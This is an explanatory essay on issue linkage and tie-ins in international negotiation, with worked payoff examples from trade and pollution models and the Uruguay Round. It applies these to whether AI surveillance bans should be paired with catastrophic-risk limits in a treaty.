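# Issue linkage in negotiation: when added issues help or block an agreement, and what this means for pairing AI surveillance bans with catastrophic-risk limits

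## What does it mean to link issues in a negotiation?

Issue linkage means trying to settle two or more issues together when the parties could settle them separately. Governments have attached trade terms to military alliances and labour standards to tariff cuts. States that want international limits on catastrophic AI risks face the same choice when they decide whether to also demand a ban on AI surveillance in the same agreement.

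Catastrophic-risk limits would restrict AI capabilities, uses or development that could cause mass harm or a loss of human control. They might cap the computing power used to train a single model or forbid AI assistance with biological weapons. A surveillance ban would forbid using AI for mass surveillance, such as tracking a whole population by face, movement or private messages. It would also forbid social scoring, which means rating people on their general conduct and granting or refusing them services based on the rating. The scope of each would depend on how it was drafted.

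### The basic terms

A party's no-deal value is what it gets if the talks fail. For example, a used-car seller with a dealer's offer of $5,000 has a no-deal value of $5,000. Setting this value at zero makes worked examples simpler, because gains and losses can be counted from there. In *Entangling Alliances*, a paper on how American presidents link issues, Musgrave (2010) calls this value the "reversion point" and assumes it is the status quo, so policy stays where it was if nobody signs. That assumption suits a tariff dispute better than it suits AI, because AI capabilities keep growing during the talks and failure to reach a deal may lead to something worse than today's situation.

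The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. If a seller will accept no less than $5,000 for a car and a buyer will pay up to $6,000, the zone lies between those prices. If the buyer's limit is $4,500, there is no zone, and even skilled negotiators could not agree on a price. Parties can also overlook a zone that does exist because of "fixed-pie bias", the assumption that one side can gain only what the other loses. According to *Negotiating Agreement in Politics*, a report for the American Political Science Association (Mansbridge and Martin 2013), this bias can blind up to 60% of participants to the gains available.

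Issue linkage means negotiating issues together that could have been settled separately, as when an employee settles pay and home working with the boss in one conversation instead of two. A side payment is money, or a concession on another matter, given to a party that would otherwise lose from a deal. For example, a homeowner who wants to build an extension might pay for the neighbour's new fence. A package deal settles several issues at once, so that each party's gains on some issues make up for its losses on others, as when one flatmate takes on all the cooking and the other all the cleaning.

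Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, defines linkage as "the simultaneous discussion of two or more issues for joint settlement" and counts issues as linked only if the parties could have negotiated them separately. If they could not have, we can't infer anything about bargaining tactics from finding the issues in one treaty. The Law of the Sea treaty is a doubtful case, since it is debatable whether governments could have settled shipping on the surface, fishing below it and drilling on the sea floor in three separate treaties. A military alliance with a trade clause is a clear case, because states often negotiate trade and defence separately. For example, the defence pact that Britain and Jordan signed in 1946 also promised that each would treat the other's commerce as well as any other country's.

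Side payments and linked issues shade into each other. When the Obama administration was looking for countries to take detainees from the Guantánamo Bay prison, it told Slovenia to accept one if it wanted a meeting with the president, and it offered the island state of Kiribati incentives worth millions of dollars. Yemen's president, whom American officials had approached about a rehabilitation programme, asked how many dollars the United States would bring. Poast treats money in such a case as one more issue on the table, with its own haggling over the price. (The exchange with Slovenia never happened.)

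Governments face drawbacks whether they link issues or negotiate them separately. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018), a survey of the economic theory, begins from the idea that parties who can exchange concessions freely will reach an efficient bargain. This seems to favour negotiating everything at once, but every added issue and country makes the bargaining slower and harder. Negotiating issues separately leaves fewer ways to balance a deal, because states rarely pay each other the cash that could in principle even out any imbalance.

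### An option or a condition

A government that calls for a surveillance ban alongside catastrophic-risk limits may be negotiating both together to look for trades between them, or it may be refusing to sign one without the other. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2001) call the first issue linkage, which is the possibility of forming agreements over several issues. They call the second a tie-in, which requires agreements to span the issues and so rules out single-issue deals.

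Two countries negotiating over catastrophic-risk limits and a surveillance ban can end up with no deal, only the limits, only the ban, or both. Linkage leaves all four outcomes possible, while a tie-in rules out the two single-issue deals, so the countries must agree to both or neither.

A tie-in rules out more combinations of agreements when more countries are involved. With three countries, each issue allows five groupings: all three cooperate, one of the three possible pairs does, or nobody does. If governments can settle two issues separately, there are 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. A tie-in requires the same countries to cooperate on both issues, which leaves only five. The twenty it rules out include any in which all three countries accept catastrophic-risk limits but only two sign the surveillance ban.

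Conconi and Perroni build their model around this freedom to have different partners on different issues. Countries first form binding agreements, then choose their policies jointly with their partners in an agreement and independently of everyone else. A proposed set of agreements survives if no group of countries can make an alternative arrangement among themselves that leaves them better off and would itself be stable. Countries may end up trading across issues in this process because they find it worthwhile.

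A tie-in, by contrast, is a rule imposed on the negotiation from outside that limits the objections a country can raise. In the trade and pollution example, a country that wants to leave the environmental agreement must also leave the trade agreement. This rules out some tempting exits, but it also removes some of the responses other countries could have used to deter an exit. A tie-in can therefore make a worldwide agreement either more stable or less stable, depending on the payoffs.

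The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO), used a tie-in called a "single undertaking". As Conconi describes it, governments decided at the outset that members would have to accept most of the agreements as a package, including rules on investment and intellectual property that went well beyond tariffs. In *Linkages*, a law article about attaching other subjects to trade, Leebron (2002) judges that many countries would not have joined the round's agreement on services on its own.

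A single country can create a tie-in without a formal rule of procedure. If the catastrophic-risk limits would be worth little without its signature, it can refuse to sign them unless the others sign the surveillance ban. People who argue for "including" surveillance in AI talks often don't say whether they mean this or something much looser, and the two need quite different evidence.

### Kinds of linkage

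In a 2016 review, the economist Giovanni Maggi sorts linkage by the point at which one issue starts to affect another, a scheme Conconi adopts. The trade examples below come from Conconi's survey, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

| Kind | How the issues meet | In trade policy | In AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation linkage | Governments bargain over both issues in one negotiation | A large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for stricter labour or environmental standards | The same talks cover surveillance and catastrophic risks |
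| Enforcement linkage | A breach on one issue brings penalties on another | The European Union can withdraw tariff preferences from a developing country that violates conventions on forced labour | A state that breaks the surveillance ban loses technical help it receives under the catastrophic-risk limits |
| Participation linkage | Sanctions or benefits on one issue draw countries into an agreement on another | Countries impose trade sanctions on states that stay out of an environmental agreement | States that refuse to join the surveillance ban face export controls on AI chips |

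A treaty can have one of these without the others. Conconi cites a 2010 comparison by Horn and colleagues of 14 European Union trade agreements with 14 American ones. The European agreements contained almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the WTO's mandate, such as labour and environmental standards, but many of their obligations had no legal force. European negotiators had included these subjects in the bargain but often given nobody the means to punish a breach. A surveillance clause in an AI treaty could easily be unenforceable too.

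An older distinction concerns why parties join issues. In substantive linkage, the issues affect each other, so settling one changes what the parties should want on the other. In tactical linkage, a party joins them for leverage. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, credits the discussion of this pair to the political scientist Kenneth Oye. Haas also has a category called "fragmented" linkage, but the two-way distinction lasted. *The Role of Issues in Negotiation* (2021), a review of experiments and case studies, still divides linkage into substantive and tactical, and it includes removing issues as well as adding them.

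Nuclear arms control is an example of substantive linkage. Warheads on submarines, land-based missiles and bombers can partly replace one another, so a limit on one kind changes the value of the others. Musgrave describes a tactical case in which President Nixon, between 1969 and 1972, tied the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture under American occupation, to limits on Japanese textile exports. The textile trade had no bearing on who should govern Okinawa. Nixon had similar leverage over Taiwan and South Korea, whose textiles threatened American producers in much the same way, but he chose not to use it.

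Observers do not always agree on what kind of link a case shows. Haas argues that the boundaries of an "issue" move as knowledge and goals change, so subjects that once looked separate can come to look like one problem. In the 1970s, a United Nations programme combined the price problems of many raw materials into one negotiation. The scholar Robert Rothstein considered that link essentially tactical, a way to hold together the Group of 77, a diverse coalition of developing countries. Haas relied heavily on Rothstein's account but still used the case to illustrate how issues come to form a larger whole.

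Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, analysed linkage in terms of states' bargaining positions rather than the subject matter of the issues. He defined it as a state making its conduct on one issue contingent on another state's behaviour on a different issue. Using simple games in which two states each have two possible moves, Stein distinguished coerced, threat-induced and mutual linkage. Mutual linkage can help both states escape an outcome that they each find worse than some available alternative. Threat-induced linkage depends on whether the other side believes the threat, which depends partly on whether the threatened act could be undone afterwards.

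Leebron reports a test that Oye later proposed for distinguishing "extortion" from "exchange". Linkage is extortion if the party insisting on it would gain from cooperating on the original issue whatever the other side did about the added one. For example, a government might believe that catastrophic-risk limits would make its own citizens safer even if no other country changed its surveillance practices. If it refused to sign until it got a surveillance ban, it would meet Oye's definition of extortion, however good its motives, and it would harm itself by carrying out the threat. Leebron doubts that the distinction is that clear, because parties also bargain over how to divide the gains from a deal, and under Oye's test ordinary insistence on reciprocity could count as extortion too.

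### Which kind would the two AI proposals form?

AI surveillance bans and catastrophic-risk limits pass Poast's test because states could choose whether to negotiate them together. They could cap the training of the largest models without restricting surveillance cameras, or outlaw social scoring without regulating those models.

The case for calling the link substantive rests partly on shared technology. A general-purpose model capable enough to raise catastrophic worries can also read intercepted messages or search video on a huge scale, and the same kinds of chips run general-purpose models and surveillance systems. But much surveillance does not need such a model. Face recognition worked well on small, specialised systems years ago, so a cap on the most advanced training would leave most of it unaffected. A surveillance ban would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model and using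 it for other purposes.

Inspections also overlap only in part. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to know where large stocks of chips are and roughly what the data centres do with them. Those records and visits could also help to locate a large surveillance system. But they would not show whose data the system processes or for what purpose, which inspectors would need to know to verify a ban on a particular use. To find out, they would need access to police and intelligence systems, where few governments of any kind welcome foreigners. Verifying catastrophic-risk limits may also require closely monitoring who uses computing power, and the drafters of a surveillance ban would have to allow that monitoring.

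Another argument for a substantive link is that the two issues share a goal. If a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow counts as a catastrophe, then mass surveillance belongs with the other catastrophic risks. Haas suggests checking whether negotiators have begun to regroup separate items under a larger heading, and whether all of them, including those who would have to give something up, are coming to accept the idea behind it. Until governments that rely on surveillance accept that idea, they will see the link as tactical, even if its advocates see it as substantive.

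Linking surveillance bans to catastrophic-risk limits would also require negotiators to agree on which surveillance practices are serious enough to include alongside catastrophic risks, a question that neither issue raises alone. Leebron points out a similar problem in trade, where countries that have signed the same human rights treaties would probably still disagree about which rights are fundamental enough to build into a trade regime.

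The link between the two proposals looks mostly tactical, and substantive only where both involve the same hardware and inspections. That overlap is a reason to design their inspection rules together, but a much weaker reason for a tie-in, because inspectors can count chips under one agreement even if the other never comes into force.

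## When does adding an issue make an agreement possible?

Linking two issues can help even when they are unrelated. A purely tactical link can make a deal possible if each side concedes something that matters less to it than to the other side.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known linkage proposals of the time looked like attempts to transfer bargaining power from one issue to others. Their theory concerns a more benign use of linkage. A deal can benefit two countries overall but leave one of them worse off. Cash could compensate that country, but governments rarely pay it. Adding a second issue that favors the losing country can compensate it instead.

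### Trading a loss for a gain

Suppose country A lies downstream of country B on a polluted river, and B wants to sell more food to A. If they make no deal, each country's payoff is zero.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 alone: B cleans up the river | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Issue 2 alone: A admits B's farm exports | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Both | +3 | +3 | +6 |

The countries can't agree on the clean-up or the farm deal separately, because B would refuse the clean-up and A would refuse the farm deal. Each country gains 3 if they do both, so both can accept the package.

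If the governments were willing to use cash, they wouldn't need the package. A could pay B anything between 2 and 6 to clean up the river, and B could pay A anything between 3 and 5 to open its market. But voters may resent paying a foreign polluter to stop polluting, even if they would accept more food imports as part of a treaty.

Adding an issue can make an agreement possible even if the two sides would lose more than they gain, in total, from that issue alone. If the farm deal were worth only 2.5 to B, A would lose more from it than B gained, and countries that could pay each other in cash would drop it. Without cash payments, A might open its market anyway to get the river cleaned, because the package would give A +3 and B +0.5.

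The even split in the table comes from the numbers chosen. Musgrave thinks such balanced bargains are less interesting and important than cases where a strong state uses linkage to impose a lopsided deal, as Nixon did with Okinawa and textiles. The no-deal value in the table is also fixed. If A could threaten to stop importing food from B, B might sign a package that left it worse off than before the talks began, because refusing would be even worse.

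### Creating a zone of possible agreement, or widening one

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) examined what happens when negotiators add or remove issues and parties. An added issue can create a zone of possible agreement or widen an existing one. It can also shrink or destroy the zone, or give one side all the gains.

The used-car sale shows the two helpful effects. The seller wants at least $5,000 and the buyer will pay at most $4,500, so there is no zone of agreement. But the seller also has a set of winter tyres that would fetch $200 elsewhere, and the buyer would otherwise spend $900 on a set. With the tyres included, the seller needs at least $5,200 and the buyer will pay up to $5,400, so there is now a $200 zone. If the buyer had been willing to pay $6,000 for the car alone, adding the tyres would have widened the zone from $1,000 to $1,700.

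With a wider zone, the two sides can misjudge each other by more and still reach an agreement, but the width doesn't determine who gets the extra value. A seller who bargained well could keep most of the $700 that the tyres add.

Harvard's Program on Negotiation, which advises business negotiators, is more enthusiastic about adding issues than Sebenius is. It describes a customer and a supplier who settle the unit price early and so lose the chance to trade small changes in price for better terms on delivery or contract length. It concludes that the complexity of added issues is "almost always a plus for all parties". Sebenius warns of unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues, bargaining costs and the amount of information negotiators need. That caution seems right for treaties, because two firms can quickly drop a clause that causes trouble, but governments have to go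 back to the ministries and industries that asked for it.

In the river example, the package is worth 3 to each country before bargaining costs. If the longer talks reduce that by 1, each country gains 2. If they reduce it by more than 3, both countries do better not to negotiate.

Negotiators must also judge whether a concession on one issue is worth a gain on another. Sebenius notes that analysts have applied formal scoring methods to this problem, including in talks on the Panama Canal and on American bases in the Philippines. A delegation that gets its scores wrong can trade away something its government valued more than what it received.

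### A model of separate and joint talks

Adding up gains and losses shows only whether a package could pass. The economists Horstmann, Markusen and Robles built a model of two countries and two issues that predicts which package the countries would choose and how well they would have done by negotiating the issues separately.

In their model, each issue creates a benefit for the countries to divide. A's share of the benefit from issue 1 is x, and B's share of the benefit from issue 2 is y. The countries' payoffs are:

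U_A = b₁sx + (1 − y − c₂)

U_B = (s − sx − c₁) + b₂y

Issue 1 produces a benefit of size s, and issue 2 produces a benefit of size 1. A values each unit of issue 1's benefit b₁ times as much as a unit of issue 2's, and B values each unit of issue 2's benefit b₂ times as much as a unit of issue 1's, where b₁ and b₂ are both greater than 1. Each country makes the sacrifice for the issue it cares less about, so B gives up c₁ to produce issue 1's benefit and A gives up c₂ to produce issue 2's.

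In the river example, c₁ is what the clean-up costs B and c₂ is what opening the market costs A. The share x could reflect how much of the work takes place near A's towns instead of B's. The share y could reflect how much of the gain from farm trade goes to B's exporters and how much goes to A in import fees.

In the model's terms, A has a "comparative interest" in issue 1, and B has one in issue 2. The idea is adapted from comparative advantage, the theory that a country gains by exporting what it makes relatively cheaply and importing the rest. Here a country "exports" concessions on the issue it cares relatively little about.

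The countries take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. When they lose very little by waiting for the next offer, they end up close to the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. For example, two people who will get nothing unless they agree on how to split $10 would take $5 each, because 5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4 or the product of any other split.

In separate talks, the countries bargain over both issues at the same time but cannot trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. Joint talks in this model are a tie-in, because every offer covers both issues and the other country must accept or reject the whole offer.

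#### When both issues could pass alone

Suppose the issues are the same size (s = 1), each country values its favoured issue three times as much as the other (b₁ = b₂ = 3), and each cost is 0.5. In separate talks on the river, B needs half the benefit to cover its cost. The countries split the other half equally, so A gets a quarter of the benefit and B gets three quarters. A values its quarter at 0.75, and B is left with 0.25 after its cost. The roles are reversed in the farm talks, so each country gains 1.0 in total.

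In joint talks, A gets the whole benefit of the clean-up, worth 3 to it, and loses 0.5 by opening its market. B gets the whole benefit of the farm deal, also worth 3, and loses 0.5 on the clean-up. Each country has a net gain of 2.5.

| Cost to A of issue 2 | Separate talks: A | Separate talks: B | Joint talks: A | Joint talks: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

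These figures come from the model's formulas, not from real negotiations. Separate talks do badly because A can compensate B for cleaning the river only with a share of the clean-up, which A values three times as much as B does. In joint talks, A can offer farm concessions instead.

Proposition 1 of the model generalizes this. If each issue has a positive cost smaller than its benefit (s > c₁ > 0 and 1 > c₂ > 0), both countries do strictly better in joint talks than in separate ones. Separate talks always leave each country holding some of what the other values more, so a better deal for both must exist. The harder part of the proof shows that neither country can capture the whole improvement.

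The example shows why it can't. If a deal gave B only the 1.0 it would get in separate talks, A could gain at most 3.0, and the product of their gains would be at most 3.0. If each country gains 2.5, the product is 6.25, so the bargaining moves towards that deal.

#### When one issue could not pass alone

Now suppose that opening its market costs A 1.5. A would refuse the farm deal on its own, because even the deal's whole benefit would be worth only 1 to A. In separate talks only the clean-up passes, leaving A with 0.75 and B with 0.25. In joint talks, A gets a clean-up worth 3 at a cost of 1.5, while B gets a farm deal worth 3 at a cost of 0.5. A's payoff doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, even though A can only lose on the farm issue. If opening its market costs A still more, A can do worse in joint talks than in separate ones.

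A government should not refuse to discuss an issue just because it would lose on that issue taken alone. But it needs to ask what it would get in return and how likely it is to get it.

#### When linkage helps only one side, or neither

The gains depend on the countries having different priorities. If each country cared equally about both issues (b₁ = b₂ = 1) and costs were still 0.5, each would get 0.5 whether they negotiated the issues separately or together.

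One country can also capture all the gains from joint talks. Suppose there are no costs and the river issue is only a fifth the size of the farm issue. In separate talks, A gets 0.8 and B gets 1.6. In joint talks, B's payoff rises to 2.4 and A's stays at 0.8. The river benefit is too small to give A the 0.8 it got in separate talks, so A still needs a share of the farm benefit. B would press for joint talks, and A would be indifferent.

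The order in which countries settle issues also matters. Suppose again that the issues are equally large and there are still no costs. Each country gets 2.0 in separate talks held at the same time and 3.0 in joint talks. If the countries settle the river first and put that agreement into effect before discussing farming, A gets 3.5 and B gets only 1.5. B concedes more over the river because it is impatient to reach the farm talks it cares about. Once A has its clean-up, it loses little by holding out over farming. A would therefore rather settle its own issue first than negotiate jointly, and B should insist on joint talks.

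Conconi describes a similar result from the economist Brian Copeland about trade and global pollution. Countries that export goods whose production pollutes heavily prefer to secure free trade before they negotiate over pollution. The trade deal commits them to making more of these goods, which strengthens their bargaining position in the pollution talks. Countries that import these goods prefer to negotiate trade and pollution together.

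#### An illustration with trade and pollution

Horstmann, Markusen and Robles also simulated two trading economies, one ten times the size of the other. Both began with tariffs of 50%, and pollution spread only from the small country to the large one. Cleaning up the pollution alone raised welfare in the large country by 10% and lowered it in the small country by 7.5%. Free trade alone lowered the large country's welfare by 0.77% and raised the small country's by 21.27%. Neither deal would pass on its own, but together they left the large country 9.23% better off and the small one 13.77% better off.

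The economists set up the simulation to fit the theory, so it isn't independent evidence for it. They think the North American trade talks may be a real-world parallel. The United States wanted rules on services and investment that Canada and Mexico expected to gain nothing from. The economists guess that the talks would have failed without those rules, because there was little American support for a deal on goods alone.

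### Using a second issue to discourage free riding

So far, countries have rejected deals because they would lose from them. A country can also stay out of a deal that would benefit it, because it will benefit from the members' efforts without joining. Cutting greenhouse gases is the usual example.

Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe how negotiators could help a climate agreement by linking it to a second agreement whose benefits they can keep from outsiders, such as shared research. A country that wants the research then has to cut its emissions too.

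Linking research cooperation to emissions cuts can weaken the research agreement, because countries that would have shared research may leave rather than accept the cuts. Carraro and Marchiori therefore ask whether governments would choose linkage if they all had to approve it before the talks began. The answer depends partly on how well members can keep the benefits to themselves.

A surveillance ban would be poorly suited to this role. A government that relies on surveillance would be glad to stay outside the ban, so excluding it would be no punishment. Access to advanced chips or shared safety research would work better, because outsiders would want it.

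### The conditions for a successful trade

Different priorities can come from circumstances as well as tastes. In Musgrave's example, two policies each range from 0 to 1. A foreign government wants both at 0, the US Congress wants both at 1, and each side gives the two policies equal weight. One policy is now at 0.75 and the other at 0.25. Changing either policy alone would move it away from what one side wants, so both are deadlocked.

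Moving both policies to 0.5 would bring the overall position closer to each side's goal, reducing the distance from about 0.79 to about 0.71. This works because Musgrave measures distance in a straight line across both policies, so being far from the goal on one policy leaves a side worse off than being moderately far on both. If each side instead added its distances on the two policies, its total would be 1.0 before and after the move, and neither side would have a reason to trade.

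Concessions also work better if governments can make them in parts. Suppose the farm deal costs A 7 and gives B 10, while the clean-up still gives A 6 and costs B 2. A would refuse the full package because it would lose 1. If A can open its market halfway, at half the cost to A and half the benefit to B, the package gives A 2.5 and B 3. A surveillance ban might similarly cover social scoring but not police cameras, although a government that cared mainly about the cameras might consider that a poor offer.

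Each side has to trust the other to keep its promise. B might need ten years to clean up the river, while A could open its market in a week and would then have to hope that B kept working. Governments can carry out an exchange in stages, and they may be able to punish a breach on one issue with penalties on the other.

Even honest partners may want to leave an agreement if circumstances change. *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019) models two countries that sign agreements before they know how well each issue will turn out for them. Either country can later leave an agreement, which ends it for both countries. If one agreement covers both issues, a country that leaves loses cooperation on both issues.

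Suppose two countries are negotiating over two issues. Each issue has an even chance of turning out well for a country, worth +4, or badly, worth −1, independently of the other issue and the other country. If each issue has its own agreement, a country leaves any agreement that turns out badly for it, which ends that agreement for both, and each country can expect to gain 2.0 in total. If a single agreement covers both issues, a country stays when only one turns out badly, because the gain on the other outweighs the loss, and the expected gain rises to about 2.6.

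If a bad result is worth −3 instead, the single agreement is worth only about 1.9 to each country, while the separate agreements are still worth 2.0. This is true even though each issue is worth having on average and a good result still outweighs a bad one. A country with one good and one bad result would stay in the single agreement and bear a large loss that it could have escaped under separate ones. The model leaves out any links between the issues, but it gives governments a reason to be careful about combining two agreements with uncertain costs. AI agreements would probably have uncertain costs, because nobody can be sure what AI systems will be able to do in five years.

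Finally, each side's loss on one issue has to be small enough for its gain on the other to offset. In the river example, the clean-up is worth 6 to A, so A will never accept a farm deal that leaves it more than 6 worse off, however much B would gain. A government that believed it needed mass surveillance to stay in power might consider its loss from a ban greater than anything it could gain from the catastrophic-risk limits.

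### The Uruguay Round

The Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986–94) linked issues on which rich and poor countries wanted different things. The United States, Europe and Japan wanted other countries to protect their companies' valuable patents, trademarks and copyrights. Many developing countries used foreign inventions far more than they sold their own, and some did not allow patents on medicines. They had little to gain from stricter rules alone, but they wanted to sell more clothing and food to rich countries.

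The final package included the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which requires members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years from filing, including on medicines. Rich countries agreed to phase out their quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years and to bring farm trade under stronger rules. Because of the single undertaking, a developing country could not take the textile deal and refuse TRIPS.

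In the previous round, the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, negotiators had instead treated farming as a side issue, according to *Agricultural Trade*, Schoppa's review of a book by the political scientist Christina Davis. They made great progress on tariffs for manufactured goods, but Europe refused to change its farm policy and Japan kept many of its import quotas.

*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis, 2004) argues that linkage helps overcome domestic resistance to farm reform by raising the stakes of the whole negotiation, and that international institutions make the linkage more credible. The contrast between the two rounds fits this argument, although much else about world trade changed between them.

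Critics and defenders of the Uruguay package still disagree about whether developing countries gained from it. Critics point out that most developing countries had to apply most of the TRIPS rules from 2000, while rich countries kept their most valuable textile quotas until the end of 2004 and continued to subsidise their farmers heavily. Stronger patents also raised the prices of some medicines and increased royalty payments to foreign companies. Defenders reply that developing countries gained more secure access to foreign markets and a court-like system for settling disputes, which gave them some protection against larger economies imposing tariffs at will. Some also hoped that stronger patents would attract foreign investment. The poorest countries received repeated extensions of their TRIPS deadlines.

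Another objection is that "country A gains" may only mean that some of its companies gain. Conconi cites the economist Dani Rodrik, who argues that trade agreements reaching beyond tariffs result from self-interested lobbying by well-connected firms such as banks and drug companies. In one quarter of 2012, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline spent $2.12 million on lobbying on subjects including intellectual property in a later Pacific trade deal. Conconi finds no systematic evidence on whether the non-trade parts of such agreements reflect the interests of large companies. She adds that companies may push for a package that also lets governments make useful trades.

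Developing countries' decision to sign does not settle the dispute, because the United States and the European Community changed the consequences of refusing. Both left the 1947 trade agreement when they joined the WTO, so a country that stayed outside would have lost the market access that the earlier agreement guaranteed. Signing showed that developing countries preferred the package to being left out, but they might still have preferred the rules they had before the round began.

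## When does adding an issue block an agreement that was within reach?

Suppose two countries, A and B, are about to sign a fishing agreement worth +4 to A and +3 to B. A's government then says it will sign only if B also stops subsidising its shipyards.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing agreement | +4 | +3 | +7 |
| End of shipyard subsidies | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Both | +6 | −2 | +4 |

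B would now lose 2 by signing, so it refuses, and both countries lose a fishing agreement that suited them.

A could try to save the package by paying B. A payment of 3 would leave A with 3 and B with 1, which is better for both than no deal. But the fishing agreement alone gave A 4 and B 3, and no payment can make the package better than that for both, because B needs at least 5 to make up for the shipyards and A gains only 2 from the clause.

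Negotiators can therefore test a proposed addition to a deal that could already pass by adding up what the extra issue is worth to all the parties. If this joint value is negative, no repayment can leave them all better off than the original deal would. The test doesn't apply when the original deal could not pass. In the river example, a farm deal with a negative joint value still helped, because B would not have cleaned up the river without it.

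The test counts only what the issue is worth to the negotiating governments. A surveillance ban might be worth a great deal to people whose government watches them, but they take no part in the talks, so a ban can fail the test and still be a good idea. The test also assumes that a payment is worth as much to the receiver as it costs the giver, and that the loser would accept repayment at all. However, experiments have found values that people refuse to trade.

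### Rescuing the deal

Now suppose that ending the shipyard subsidies is worth +6 to A instead of +2. The clause has a joint value of +1, but B would still lose 2 from the package and refuse it. A therefore offers to cut its tariffs on B's fruit, which costs A 3 and gives B 6.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing agreement | +4 | +3 | +7 |
| End of shipyard subsidies | +6 | −5 | +1 |
| Lower fruit tariffs | −3 | +6 | +3 |
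| All three | +7 | +4 | +11 |

Both countries now do better than they would with the fishing agreement alone. If the shipyard clause were still worth only 2 to A, the fruit concession would leave B with 4, so B would sign. But A would have bargained its own gain down from 4 to 3.

A also has to guess how B will react. Suppose A gains 2 from the shipyard clause and doesn't know whether B would lose 2 or 5 from it. If B would lose 2, it still comes out 1 ahead and signs without any fruit concession. If A insists on the clause, it gets 6 if B signs and nothing if B refuses, while a deal on fishing alone would give it a certain 4. Insisting is therefore better for A only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to sign. Insisting is less risky if A can drop the demand after a refusal, but if B expects A to do that, B has a reason to refuse even when it would lose only 2.

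### When separate talks protect a deal

In the river model by Horstmann, Markusen and Robles, joint talks doubled A's payoff when A lost 1.5 by opening its market to B's farmers. The table below raises that loss and keeps everything else the same, so B still loses 0.5 from the clean-up and each country's favoured issue is still worth 3 to it.

| Cost to A of opening its market | Separate talks: A | Separate talks: B | Joint talks: A | Joint talks: B |
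|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 2.33 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In separate talks, A refuses the farm deal in every row, so only the clean-up passes and the payoffs stay the same. In joint talks, A's payoff falls as its cost rises, and once that cost exceeds about 2.33, A does better in separate talks. B prefers joint talks until A's cost reaches about 3.67, because only they let it sell more food. Between about 3.67 and 3.83, a package still exists, but both countries would get less from it than from the clean-up alone.

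If opening the market costs A more than about 3.83, A loses from every possible package. The most A could collect is the whole clean-up, worth 3 to it, plus whatever share of the farm benefit B can spare. B needs a sixth of that benefit to cover the cost of the clean-up, which leaves five-sixths, or about 0.83, for A. Joint talks in this model are a tie-in, so the countries also lose the clean-up, which they could have agreed on separately.

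Separate talks protect A because they let it commit to never settling the issue it dislikes. A can stall over farming forever without losing anything on the river. In joint talks, stalling over farming also delays the clean-up that A wants, so B knows that A cannot credibly threaten to hold out.

Adding an issue can block an agreement that was within reach only if one side would refuse that issue outright and would lose a lot from it compared with what it gets in return.

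The model also assumes that each country knows exactly what the other wants, so talks fail only when no package is acceptable to both. Real governments have to guess. If B believed that A would lose 3 by opening the market, when A would really lose 4, B would insist on joint talks in the hope of gaining 1.25 and end up with nothing.

### Three countries

An agreement between two countries ends when either leaves, but with three or more, the others can carry on, so a country thinking of leaving has to predict what they will do. Conconi and Perroni analyzed this for three identical countries that trade with one another and suffer from one another's pollution. They asked whether an agreement among all three on both trade and pollution would hold, and whether linking the two issues would change the answer.

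In one of their examples, imports make up only a tenth of demand for traded goods, so a country loses little by leaving a trade agreement. It gains more by letting the others cut pollution while it does not. The payoffs measure each country's welfare:

| Outcome | Country that leaves | Each of the other two | Allowed under a tie-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate on both issues | 0.907 | 0.907 | Yes |
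| The other two cooperate on both issues | 0.923 | 0.866 | Yes |
| Nobody cooperates on anything | 0.863 | 0.863 | Yes |
| The other two cooperate on trade only | 0.859 | 0.868 | No |

Under the tie-in, a country that leaves raises its payoff from 0.907 to 0.923. The other two could punish it by giving up all cooperation, but that would lower their own payoffs from 0.866 to 0.863. They keep cooperating instead, so the country gains by leaving and the worldwide agreement collapses.

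The tie-in breaks up a worldwide agreement that would otherwise hold. Without it, if one country leaves both agreements, the other two can stop cooperating on pollution and keep their trade agreement. This raises their payoffs from 0.866 to 0.868 and cuts the leaver's to 0.859, so a country that foresees this response stays in. Leaving only the pollution agreement would give a country 0.936 if the other two kept limiting pollution together, but they would stop, and its payoff would drop to 0.870.

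The result is the opposite in another example, where imports make up 63% of demand for traded goods. Each country gets 0.722 if all three cooperate on both issues, but a country that leaves only the pollution agreement gets 0.742. The other two can't credibly threaten to punish it by ending their own pollution limits, because they would each get 0.696 if they did and 0.697 if they didn't. Linking the two agreements means that a country that leaves one must also give up the other, which would cut its payoff to 0.642, so it stays.

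A tie-in tends to stabilise the worldwide agreement when trade matters a lot compared with pollution and the remaining countries would keep limiting pollution after a country left. It tends to destabilise the agreement when trade matters little and, without the tie-in, the remaining countries would have deterred an exit by dropping only the pollution agreement. Conconi and Perroni conclude that tie-ins suit small environmental problems better than large ones such as climate change.

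They also tried 190 combinations of the import share and a measure of how pollution damage grows. The tie-in changed whether the worldwide agreement would hold in 37% of them. It helped in nine out of ten of those, or roughly 63 combinations, and hurt in the other 7 or so.

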